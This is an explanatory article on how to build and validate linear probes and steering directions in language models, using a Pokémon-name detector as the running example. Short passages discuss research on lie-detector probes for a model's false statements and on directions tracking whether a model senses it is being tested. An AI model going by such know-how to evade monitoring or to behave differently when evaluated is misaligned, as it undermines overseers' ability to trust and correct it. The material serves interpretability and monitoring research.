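### A Pokémon test that used pictures

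The 2026 blog post *Who's that Pokémon?* describes a hobbyist's similar experiment, which used pictures instead of text. The hobbyist showed about 500 Pokémon and about 500 unrelated images to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that accepts both images and text. The model turns each picture into 196 image tokens. At each layer, the hobbyist averaged the residual stream over these tokens and subtracted the average for the unrelated images, which gave one vector per Pokémon and layer.

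At layer 24, these vectors had a lot in common. Even those for Pidgey, a small bird, and Magneton, a cluster of magnets, had a cosine similarity of 0.48. Averaging all the vectors would give the difference of means between Pokémon and the controls. The shared part could be a Pokémon direction, but because the controls were unrelated images, it could equally well represent cartoon creatures.

The post's author used an image generator to make pictures of Pokémon that don't exist. Their vectors had similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 to those of the closest real Pokémon, which is within the range for pairs of real Pokémon. Photographs of things such as a dog, a cat and a tree reached only 0.3 to 0.4. So the shared part does not depend on the creature being a real Pokémon. It could represent a drawing style or the property of looking like a Pokémon, and pictures of Digimon would help to tell which. The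 author was mainly interested in how Pokémon differ from each other, and points out that they all look like cartoon animals or robots.

### Putting the names into sentences

In text, the simplest design is to put every name, Pokémon or not, into the same set of neutral templates, such as "The next name on the list is ___". The probe then can't use the rest of the sentence to predict the label.

Abstract concepts need more work because no single word identifies them. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used short passages from old books as templates and had a language model write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" expresses ambition and "I need the followers to see this" does not. They then prompted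 the model to label all the sentences and kept only pairs whose labels differed. They warn that subtle patterns may still reveal the label, and that the same model wrote both the training and the test sentences.

Some Pokémon have names that are also ordinary words. Hämäläinen and colleagues tried a word-association model built from general web text. It contained only two of the 151 original Pokémon, Persian and Ditto, and they were there only because the words have other meanings. A neutral template doesn't make clear whether "Persian" means the Pokémon, so these names should stay out of the main dataset.

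They make an excellent separate test, though. Compare these sentences:

- "For the battle, the trainer chose his Persian" (Pokémon)
- "For the living room, the couple chose a Persian" (carpet)
- "Between Pokémon battles, the trainer studied Persian" (language)

Every sentence ends with the same name, so a probe at that word can't classify them by the name alone. The sentence about the language also tests whether the probe responds to the topic of Pokémon in general. The clues must come before the name because later words can't affect the activation at the name.

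A dataset should also have many templates. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model senses that someone is testing it. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts worded like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël kept the tasks the same and varied only the wording around them. Directions from the same wording but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Collecting more tasks would therefore have made the result look very stable without making it less dependent on the wording.

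Wording should affect a Pokémon direction less than it did in Noël's experiment, where it was the only difference between the two groups. Here both groups share the same templates, and only the names differ. This is easy to check by computing a direction from each template separately and measuring the cosines between them.

### Which token, and which layer?

Research on how models assemble words suggests reading "Pikachu" at its last token, "achu". Another option is to average the activations over the whole name. Gurnee and colleagues take an average or a maximum when they can't know in advance on which tokens a neuron will fire. They point out that this loses detail, since an average over a French text can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. Averaging over "Pikachu" has another drawback, because half of the average comes from "Pik", where the model hasn't yet processed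 "achu" and its activations may contain no sign of a Pokémon.

For longer texts, the evidence is mixed on whether to average activations across tokens or use only the last token's. The research group EleutherAI found that averages usually did better on one collection of datasets and last tokens on another. It also tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and these mostly matched whichever of the two simpler methods was better for the dataset.

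A probe on averaged activations can also be accurate without using anything the model's layers compute. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token embeddings of each text in Llama-3-8B, and a probe for ambition on those averages was 87% accurate. Embeddings contain no context, so the probe must have relied on the choice of words. A probe on the last token's embedding alone was close to 50% accurate. A Pokémon study should therefore report a probe on the embeddings as a baseline. If that probe already classifies 90% of the names correctly, the tokens in the names are enough to classify most of them, and only the improvement in later layers can come from the model's own processing.

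To choose a layer, researchers usually fit a separate probe at each one. They should pick the best layer using a validation set, a group of examples held back for such choices, and then measure that probe's accuracy on the test set. In a model with 32 layers, picking the best of 32 test scores would overstate the probe's accuracy, because some scores will be high by luck.

The criterion for choosing a layer also has to suit the concept. *Who's that Pokémon?* chose layer 24 by looking for where the model represented two pictures of the same species most similarly, compared with pictures of different species. That is a good way to find where the model distinguishes Seel from Pidgey, but what the two have in common may be clearest at another layer. Ferrando and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, the separation between known and unknown names peaked around layer 9 of 26, so the best layer for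 recognising names may not be the best for sorting them into categories.

### Why a perfect training score proves little

Suppose the dataset has 2,000 examples and the activations have 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3-8B. Label each Pokémon $+1$ and everything else $-1$, and look for weights $w$ that reproduce every label exactly:

$$w\cdot h_i = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 2000$$

This is a system of 2,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the activations $h_i$ are linearly independent, it has a solution whatever the labels are. A probe could therefore separate the Pokémon from the other examples perfectly, but it could also perfectly fit labels we had assigned by tossing a coin.

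Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, tells us how far this goes. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, in general position, which means that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^p$ ways to divide them into two classes. The number of ways that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add one more point to the $p$ points, and consider each labelling of the old points that a boundary can separate. If one such boundary passes through the new point, we can nudge it to put the new point on either side, and so get two labellings. Otherwise we get only one. The labellings that count twice number $C(p, N-1)$, because forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom. Hence

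$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$$

A single point can have either label, so $C(1,N)=2$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli, who counted the regions into which planes through the origin divide a space.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives $2(1+3)=8$ separable labellings out of 16. When $p$ is no larger than $N$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to $2^{p-1}$, so $C(p,N)=2^p$ and every labelling is separable, as with 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. When $p=2N$, which is 8,192 examples here, exactly half of all labellings are separable, and the share soon falls towards zero as $p$ grows further. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their ambition probes on about 8,300 examples in 4,096 dimensions.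 If those examples were in general position, a probe could have perfectly fitted about one in eight of all possible labellings.

Real activations don't always meet the condition. At the embedding layer, for example, every sentence that ends in "Pikachu" gives the same vector at the last token, so no probe could label two of them differently. Researchers also usually penalise large weights, which makes arbitrary labels harder to fit. Neither fact makes the training score informative, so the evidence has to come from examples the probe wasn't trained on.

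### Splitting by species

If the dataset has 20 sentences for each species and a random fifth of the sentences goes into the test set, nearly every species will appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can then score well by memorizing names.

*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) showed how much a classifier's score can depend on memorising words that appear in both the training and the test data. Its classifiers judged whether one word in a pair implies the other, mostly in the sense that a cat is an animal. On a dataset called BLESS, split at random, the best classifier reached an F1 of 0.960. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) A classifier given only the identity of the second word, with no information about its meaning, reached the same score by learning that pairs ending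 in a word such as "animal" tend to be correct. When no word appeared in both the training and the test data, the best F1 fell to 0.665. Some of the drop may be due to having less data, since this split discarded about half of the examples, but memorised words clearly explain a good part of the original score.

A Pokémon dataset should be split by species, with all sentences about Pikachu in either the training set or the test set. Bulbasaur, Ivysaur and Venusaur should also stay together because their names share an ending. The negatives should be split by name too, or the probe can memorise which names are Digimon.

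A stricter test leaves whole groups out of the training data. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used probes to predict the locations of places from a model's activations. Even if the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could predict locations fairly well by learning where each country is from its training data. The study therefore held out whole countries and states, and whole decades for a similar probe of dates. For Pokémon, one could train on species from the first four generations of games and test on species from later generations. One could also leave all Digimon out of the training data. If the probe then classifies them as Pokémon, it has probably found a direction for collectable monsters.

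### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Researchers can also directly measure how well a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag each word has. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on this control task.

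A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Selectivity also changed which layer looked best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

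A control task for Pokémon would assign each name a label by coin toss and keep that label in every sentence. It only works if the data is split by sentence, so that the same names appear in the training and test sets. If the test set contains only new names, their labels can't be predicted, and the control accuracy will be about 50% even for a probe that memorises everything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data, which doesn't look much like a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomised model, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

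Control tasks are still standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, recommends them. High selectivity helps rule out memorisation, but it can't show that the labels stand for the intended concept. For example, if the Pokémon were the only names in the dataset that the model recognises, a probe that detected recognised names could be highly selective. The review therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property.

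Shuffling the training labels is a weaker check, because a probe trained on random labels should be right about half the time on a balanced test set, whatever the activations contain. A higher score would mainly point to a mistake in the experiment. When Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the correct ones, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. They took this as evidence that the probes had not learned the concepts by themselves, but accuracy should fall to about 50% either way.

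Their other, more informative check was to compress the activations from 4,096 dimensions to 40, which leaves a linear probe little room to memorise thousands of labels. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe still got 78% right, compared with 91% on the full activations.

It is also useful to compare the linear probe with a nonlinear one, as long as both are tested on species they weren't trained on. If a small neural network recognises 98% of unseen Pokémon and a linear probe only 80%, the activations contain information that a single direction doesn't capture. If both get 98%, a single direction is enough.

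### Changing what goes along with the concept

Held-out species come from the same dataset, so they share its accidental patterns. A harder test reverses those patterns. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined probes meant to distinguish a model's true statements from its false ones. Most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on answers the model gave while playing characters who say false things. In another version of the dataset, true statements tended to be less likely than false ones and to go against the model's instructions. Some probes that had done well before scored below 0.5 on this version, worse than guessing, which suggests that they had been tracking likelihood or obedience to instructions.

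The equivalent test set for Pokémon puts Pokémon in unlikely contexts ("She embroidered the apron with a Snorlax") and uses other words from sentences about Pokémon as negatives ("Ash reached for his backpack"). A probe that detects the general topic would score "backpack" higher than "Snorlax".

Translation is another good test, because many species have different names in other languages. Charmander is Salamèche in French and Glumanda in German. A probe trained on English names that also classifies Glumanda as a Pokémon can't be relying on the spelling of "Charmander". A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model may not have learned the German name, so the researcher should first ask the model what a Glumanda is. Pikachu has the same name in all three languages, so it can't be used for this test.

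Noël also checks the test set itself by scoring it with directions that contain no information about the concept. In the studies of test awareness, such directions reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. The examples labelled as tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so the two groups were easy to tell apart by form alone. If a direction for capital letters separates the Pokémon from the negatives with an AUROC of 0.85, a Pokémon probe with an AUROC of 0.9 is not impressive.

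All these checks leave open whether the model uses the direction, which only interventions can settle.

### Finding a rare concept in ordinary text

A balanced test set makes a probe look better than it will be in practice, because Pokémon are rare in ordinary text. Suppose that they account for 0.04% of the positions that the probe reads (an invented figure, and probably a generous one). The probe has a recall of 99%, which means that it flags 99% of the Pokémon, and it wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million positions, there are 400 Pokémon, and it flags 396 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,600, which is 9,996. Its precision, the share of flagged positions that really are Pokémon, is

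$$\frac{396}{396+9996} \approx 3.8\%$$

On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same probe would have a precision of 99%. In ordinary text, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04% for half of its positive predictions to be correct.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report recall at the threshold where the false-positive rate is 1%. For Pokémon in ordinary text, even that rate is about 25 times too high. Small test sets can't measure the much lower rate needed. A probe with a false-positive rate of 0.04% would most likely make no errors on a set of 1,000 negatives.

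Something like this happened to Gurnee and colleagues with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. On a dataset whose negatives were random tokens from outside titles, it had an F1 above 0.95. But when they counted everything that activated the neuron, paper titles made up less than half. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they had hardly affected the score. (Low precision can also be a clue that the model's own feature is broader than the concept.)

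The same procedure would work for a Pokémon probe. A researcher can run the probe over a few million tokens of ordinary text, read what it flags, add the mistakes to the negative examples and retrain it. The researcher then needs fresh text to test the new probe, because its training set now includes the old probe's worst mistakes.

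## Why do a difference of means and a trained classifier give different directions?

There are two common ways to get a direction from the activations for Pokémon names and suitable negatives. One is to subtract the average activation of the negatives from the average activation of the Pokémon. The other is to train a linear classifier and take its weights. The results can point in very different directions, and more data would not bring them together, because the two methods estimate different things. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied three language models and looked at directions that separated true answers from false ones, or good reviews from bad ones, nearly as well as possible. These directions were roughly 60 to 75 degrees from the difference of means.

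### Three formulas

Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation of the Pokémon examples and $\mu_0$ that of the others. The difference of means, also called the mass-mean direction, is

$$\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

It ignores how much the activations vary within each group. The Fisher discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects for this:

$$w_F = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$$

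Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, computed from how activations vary around the average of their own group. As in Park and colleagues' inner product, the inverse makes directions with a lot of variation count for less. Of all directions, $w_F$ gives the largest value of

$$\frac{(w\cdot\Delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W\, w}$$

which is the squared gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the variance of the scores within a group.

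Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{Pokémon}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid h_i) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities, and the second penalises large weights.

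No formula gives the trained weights directly, but they are closely related to the discriminant. Suppose that each group's activations form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that both clouds have the same covariance. The logarithm of a group's density at $h$ is then $-\tfrac12(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu)$ plus a constant. Subtracting one group's from the other's cancels the terms that are quadratic in $h$ and leaves

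$$\log\frac{P(\text{Pokémon}\mid h)}{P(\text{other}\mid h)} = w_F\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

So with enough data and a negligible penalty, logistic regression finds the Fisher direction, and no other score has a higher AUROC on this kind of data.

Probes are often trained on fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, so they can usually fit the training labels perfectly. If nothing penalises large weights, the weights then keep growing during training, and their direction approaches the one that separates the two classes with the widest margin. That direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. A very strong penalty instead turns the weights towards the difference of means. Two researchers who both report "a logistic probe" may therefore have found rather different directions if they used different penalties.

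### A nuisance that overlaps with the concept

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a made-up case to explain why the two directions differ. A model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. The second feature varies from statement to statement, but is unrelated to whether the statement is true. The difference of means therefore points along the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the second feature.

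The Pokémon version, with invented numbers, needs only two dimensions. Let the activations of Pokémon names average $(2, 0)$ and those of other words $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. In both groups, the activations also vary along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, depending on how much the sentence is about video games. This nuisance has a variance of 4, and there is noise with a variance of 1 in every direction. The within-class covariance is then

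$$\Sigma_W = I + 4uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2.44 & 1.92\\ 1.92 & 3.56\end{pmatrix}$$

and the Fisher discriminant is

$$w_F = \Sigma_W^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.424\\ -0.768\end{pmatrix}$$

which is 28 degrees away from the difference of means.

The discriminant has a negative weight on the second coordinate, even though both groups average zero there, because video games raise both coordinates. A high second coordinate suggests that the sentence is about video games, so subtracting some of it corrects for what video games add to the first coordinate. For example, a video-game strength of 2 adds $(1.2, 1.6)$ to an activation. This closes 60% of the gap between an average word and an average Pokémon on the first coordinate alone, but only 17% on the discriminant.

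The correction makes the discriminant a better detector. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap between the group averages}}{\sqrt{2}\times\text{standard deviation within a group}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the difference of means, the gap is 2 and the standard deviation 1.56 (along the unit direction), which gives an AUROC of 0.82. For the discriminant, they are 2.85 and 1.69, and the AUROC is 0.88.

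As in the earlier PlayStation example, the better detector is a worse vector for steering. Written in terms of the two features, the discriminant is

$$w_F = 2.0\times(1, 0) - 0.96\,u$$

Adding the classifier's direction to an ordinary word's activation moves the word all the way to the Pokémon average, but also lowers the video-game feature by 0.96, almost half a standard deviation.

If the sentences did not vary in how much they were about video games, the discriminant would equal the difference of means. As the variance in video-game content grows, the discriminant approaches a multiple of $(1, -0.75)$, the vector perpendicular to $u$ that separated Pokémon from PlayStation earlier. With a variance of 4, the best probe still picks up a little interference from video games, because cancelling all of it would make the probe more sensitive to the other noise.

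Marks and Tegmark point out that superposition should make overlaps between feature directions common. They recommend using the difference of means to find a feature's direction, and they also tested this choice by intervening on models. To classify new examples from the same source as the training data, they multiply the difference of means by the inverse covariance, which gives the Fisher discriminant.

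### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings, and in 2014 Haufe and others explained how to interpret the two kinds of direction. A pattern, like Garg and colleagues' representation vector, describes how the measurements change with the signal of interest. A filter, like their probe vector, is a set of weights chosen to recover the signal as accurately as possible.

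A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates why one should not read a filter as a pattern. Suppose one measurement equals the signal minus some noise, and a second measurement is that noise alone. Adding the two recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter weights them equally. But the second measurement is unrelated to the signal, so its entry in the pattern is zero.

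Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the distinction to neural networks. The difference of means is a pattern and a linear probe is a filter. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the activations turns it into a pattern:

$$\text{pattern} \propto \Sigma_h\, w$$

$\Sigma_h$ is the covariance over both groups together, so it includes the spread between them as well as within them. With equal numbers of Pokémon and other words, the example gives

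$$\Sigma_h\, w_F = \begin{pmatrix}3.44 & 1.92\\ 1.92 & 3.56\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.424\\ -0.768\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3.42\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which points exactly along the difference of means. This always happens with the Fisher discriminant, so a researcher who has the labelled data can skip the probe and subtract the averages. The conversion is more useful for a probe that somebody else trained, because estimating $\Sigma_h$ takes only unlabelled text.

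Park and colleagues, working with word pairs, multiplied by an inverse covariance to get the steering vector, whereas here that multiplication gives the probe. The results differ because Park and colleagues started with a difference between unembedding vectors, which the model uses to compute token scores from the final activation, while a difference of means is a difference between activations.

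The choice of direction also matters for ablation. In the example, after removing the discriminant's direction from every activation, the group averages still differ by a vector of length 0.95, and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.62. Removing the direction of the difference of means makes the averages equal, so no linear probe can do better than guessing. Fel and colleagues prove that, in general, removing a single direction eliminates all linearly readable information about a concept only if the subtracted vector lies along the pattern.

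According to Fel and colleagues, sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of vector. The weights that compute a latent's strength from an activation are a filter, and the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction is a pattern.

### Where probing and steering work best

The two-dimensional example shows that the best probe and the best steering vector can differ, but not whether they do so in a language model. Earlier experiments had compared a trained probe with the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole family of directions between the two ends:

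$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$$

A large $\lambda$ outweighs the covariance matrix and gives a direction close to the difference of means, while a small one applies nearly the full covariance correction. Here $\lambda$ is measured in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the Pokémon example, where $\tau$ is 3, $\lambda = \tau$ gives a direction 16 degrees from the difference of means and $\lambda = 10\tau$ gives one 3 degrees away.

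Adding $\lambda I$ also makes the covariance matrix invertible, which it isn't when estimated from fewer examples than dimensions. The experiments had fewer examples than dimensions, so the small-$\lambda$ end of the family was not quite the Fisher discriminant. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the direction approaches the part of $\Delta$ that is orthogonal to all the within-class variation in the sample.

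Sadeghi and Becker used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed the directions on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. They judged steering towards truth by how much it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive words such as "great" against negative ones such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

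Comparing steering vectors fairly is difficult, since a strong enough push along almost any direction changes the output somehow. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. For each model and concept, the researchers set $K$ to the value produced by a modest push along the difference of means. A direction that changed the predictions on neutral text more was therefore limited to a smaller push.

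Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.98. It got worse as $\lambda$ increased and the direction approached the difference of means, which scored between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The best ranges for probing and steering did not overlap for either concept in any of the three models.

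They then repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, which made 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer at all. In 55 of the 59, the best ranges did not overlap, even though each range included every direction within one standard error of the best one.

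A simple calculation predicts most of this. Suppose only the component of the push along $\Delta$ affects the behaviour. Then a direction's steering effect, relative to that of the difference of means, is its cosine with $\Delta$ multiplied by how many times as hard one can push along it for the same side effect. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and one could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the probe should steer weakly. Over the whole family of directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, but the calculation underestimated several effects, including those of intermediate directions for sentiment.

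In Gemma, the difference of means steered the model well but was a poor probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of the difference that neither separates the groups nor changes the model's behaviour. So a low AUROC for the difference of means does not show that a model lacks the concept. For example, the AUROC for "is a Pokémon" could be low in Gemma even if a covariance correction would reveal a direction for it.

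### Is there something better in between?

For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, and no direction did clearly better than the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered better than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose that direction on one half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, where its effect was 27% to 56% larger than that of the difference of means, depending on the model.

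This gain depended on the text used to compute the directions. The researchers had computed them from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts made of its first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they used the steering prompts to compute the directions too, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ also became a poor steering vector, with 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means. Perhaps the averages over long reviews had picked up features that don't matter for the short prompts, and the covariance correction had removed some of them.

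The results for truthfulness were also inconsistent. An intermediate direction gave a clear gain at some other layers, such as layers 16 and 18 of Llama. It also helped in Llama and Qwen when the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, although their rotation method may have favoured the intermediate directions. The best steering vector therefore has no fixed place in the family of directions. There is stronger evidence that probing and steering work best with different parts of the family, since this result held when the texts changed and appeared wherever the rotation results allowed a comparison.

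The two directions differed less clearly for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker labelled 4,000 factual questions by whether the model gave a correct answer in any of six attempts, then steered towards "no correct answer" to make the model say that it didn't know. Steering with the difference of means turned 18% to 44% of the model's uncertain wrong answers into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of its confident wrong answers. The probe direction produced fewer abstentions than the difference of means in Llama, as expected, but did about as well in Qwen and Gemma. It is therefore hard to predict whether a Pokémon probe would make a decent steering vector.

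All these results are for directions calculated from averages and covariances. The experiments did not include logistic probes, which can differ from the discriminant when data is scarce.

### Moving a direction to another model

A probe and a steering vector also behave differently when researchers carry them from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts through two models, A and B, and fitted a linear map $M$ (plus a constant) that predicts B's activations from A's. Adding a vector $v$ to A's activation then corresponds to adding $Mv$ to B's. A probe has to travel the other way. If a second map, $M'$, predicts A's activations from B's, then

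$$w\cdot h_A \approx w\cdot(M'h_B + b') = (M'^\top w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

so the probe to use in B is $M'^\top w$. Yao, Li and Liu made the same point about changes of units, which affect offsets and probes in opposite ways. Using the wrong rule can be costly: when Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes performed close to chance.

With the right rules, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the target model's own probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5. Transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the probes' advantage comes from using AUROC, which hardly changes near 1 when the groups move a little closer together. The probes kept 65% to 79% of the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, and by that measure did better in 9 of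 the 12 cases. The cases are not independent, since they come from only three models and two concepts. The maps fitted text about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

### How stable is each estimate?

A researcher who repeated the experiment with other Pokémon and other sentences might get a different direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested this for sentiment in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They divided 15 topics into two groups, computed a direction from each group, and measured the cosine between the two directions. They repeated this with different divisions of the topics, for three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and for AfroLlama, a model for African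 languages.

The difference of means was more stable than the weights of a logistic probe in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations, and clearly more stable in 17 of them. For English messages read at the last token, difference-of-means directions computed from two halves of the data had an average cosine between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model. For the logistic weights, the range was 0.40 to 0.68. The comparison somewhat favoured the difference of means, because the researchers had used other topics to choose the layers where it was most stable. They also tried only one penalty strength for the probe.

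A probe can be accurate even if its weights vary with the sample it was trained on. In the largest Gemma model, a logistic probe classified 99% of unseen English messages correctly at a layer where the weights learned from the two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.40. Many different boundaries can separate a small dataset in thousands of dimensions, and which one training finds depends on the sample. The covariance correction is also hard to estimate from a small sample, because in 4,096 dimensions a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while a difference of means has 4,096.

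The difference of means needs enough examples too. Suppose the true difference has length 2 and each example has noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. With 1,000 examples per group, the random error has a length of about $\sqrt{4096\times 2/1000} = 2.9$, which is longer than the true difference, and two estimates from separate samples would have a cosine of about 0.33. With 10,000 per group, the cosine would be 0.83. The English messages gave similar cosines with only about 30 pairs in each half, so real activations can require far fewer examples than this calculation suggests. But for Yoruba messages read at the last token, the average cosine was between 0.11 and 0.43.

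A direction can be stable and still represent the wrong concept. In AfroLlama, Said and colleagues computed a sentiment direction by averaging activations over the tokens of the Yoruba messages at layer 2. The directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.94. But the sentiment direction also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction they computed for message length, so the two were nearly identical.

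### Birds and their backgrounds

An experiment on images gives some evidence about which direction a concept lies along. Fel and colleagues used Waterbirds, a task in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In their training pictures, every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could label every picture correctly from the background alone. They passed the pictures through DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and trained a classifier on its activations with a penalty for relying on one chosen direction. If the background lies along that direction, the penalty should force the classifier to use the bird instead. They tested the classifier on all four combinations of bird and background and reported its accuracy on the combination where it did worst.

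Penalising the difference of means between water and land backgrounds gave about 90%, while penalising the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced pictures gave about 80%. The distinction between patterns and filters predicts this difference. If a change of background moves the activations along the pattern, a classifier that ignores only the filter's direction can still respond to the change.

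Fel and colleagues also tested a range of directions between and beyond these. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and two groups of equal size,

$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 = 4\,R^2\,V$$

where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the score and the label, and $V$ is the variance of the score. The Fisher discriminant has the highest $R^2$. The difference of means has the largest gap between the groups, so it has the highest product of $R^2$ and $V$. In the Pokémon example, the discriminant's $R^2$ is 0.42, compared with 0.29 for the difference of means, but its scores have a variance of only 1.86, compared with 3.44.

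The direction with the highest $R^2V^\gamma$ is the Fisher discriminant at $\gamma = 0$ and the difference of means at $\gamma = 1$. As $\gamma$ grows further, it approaches the direction in which the activations vary most, regardless of the label. At $\gamma = 0$, accuracy on the worst combination was only 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a small neural network. This may be partly due to estimation error, since the directions were estimated from 512 pictures in 384 dimensions. Accuracy rose quickly as $\gamma$ increased, stayed level between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, and then fell. The level stretch suggests that the exact choice of $\gamma$ near the difference of means matters little here.

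### When the difference of means goes wrong

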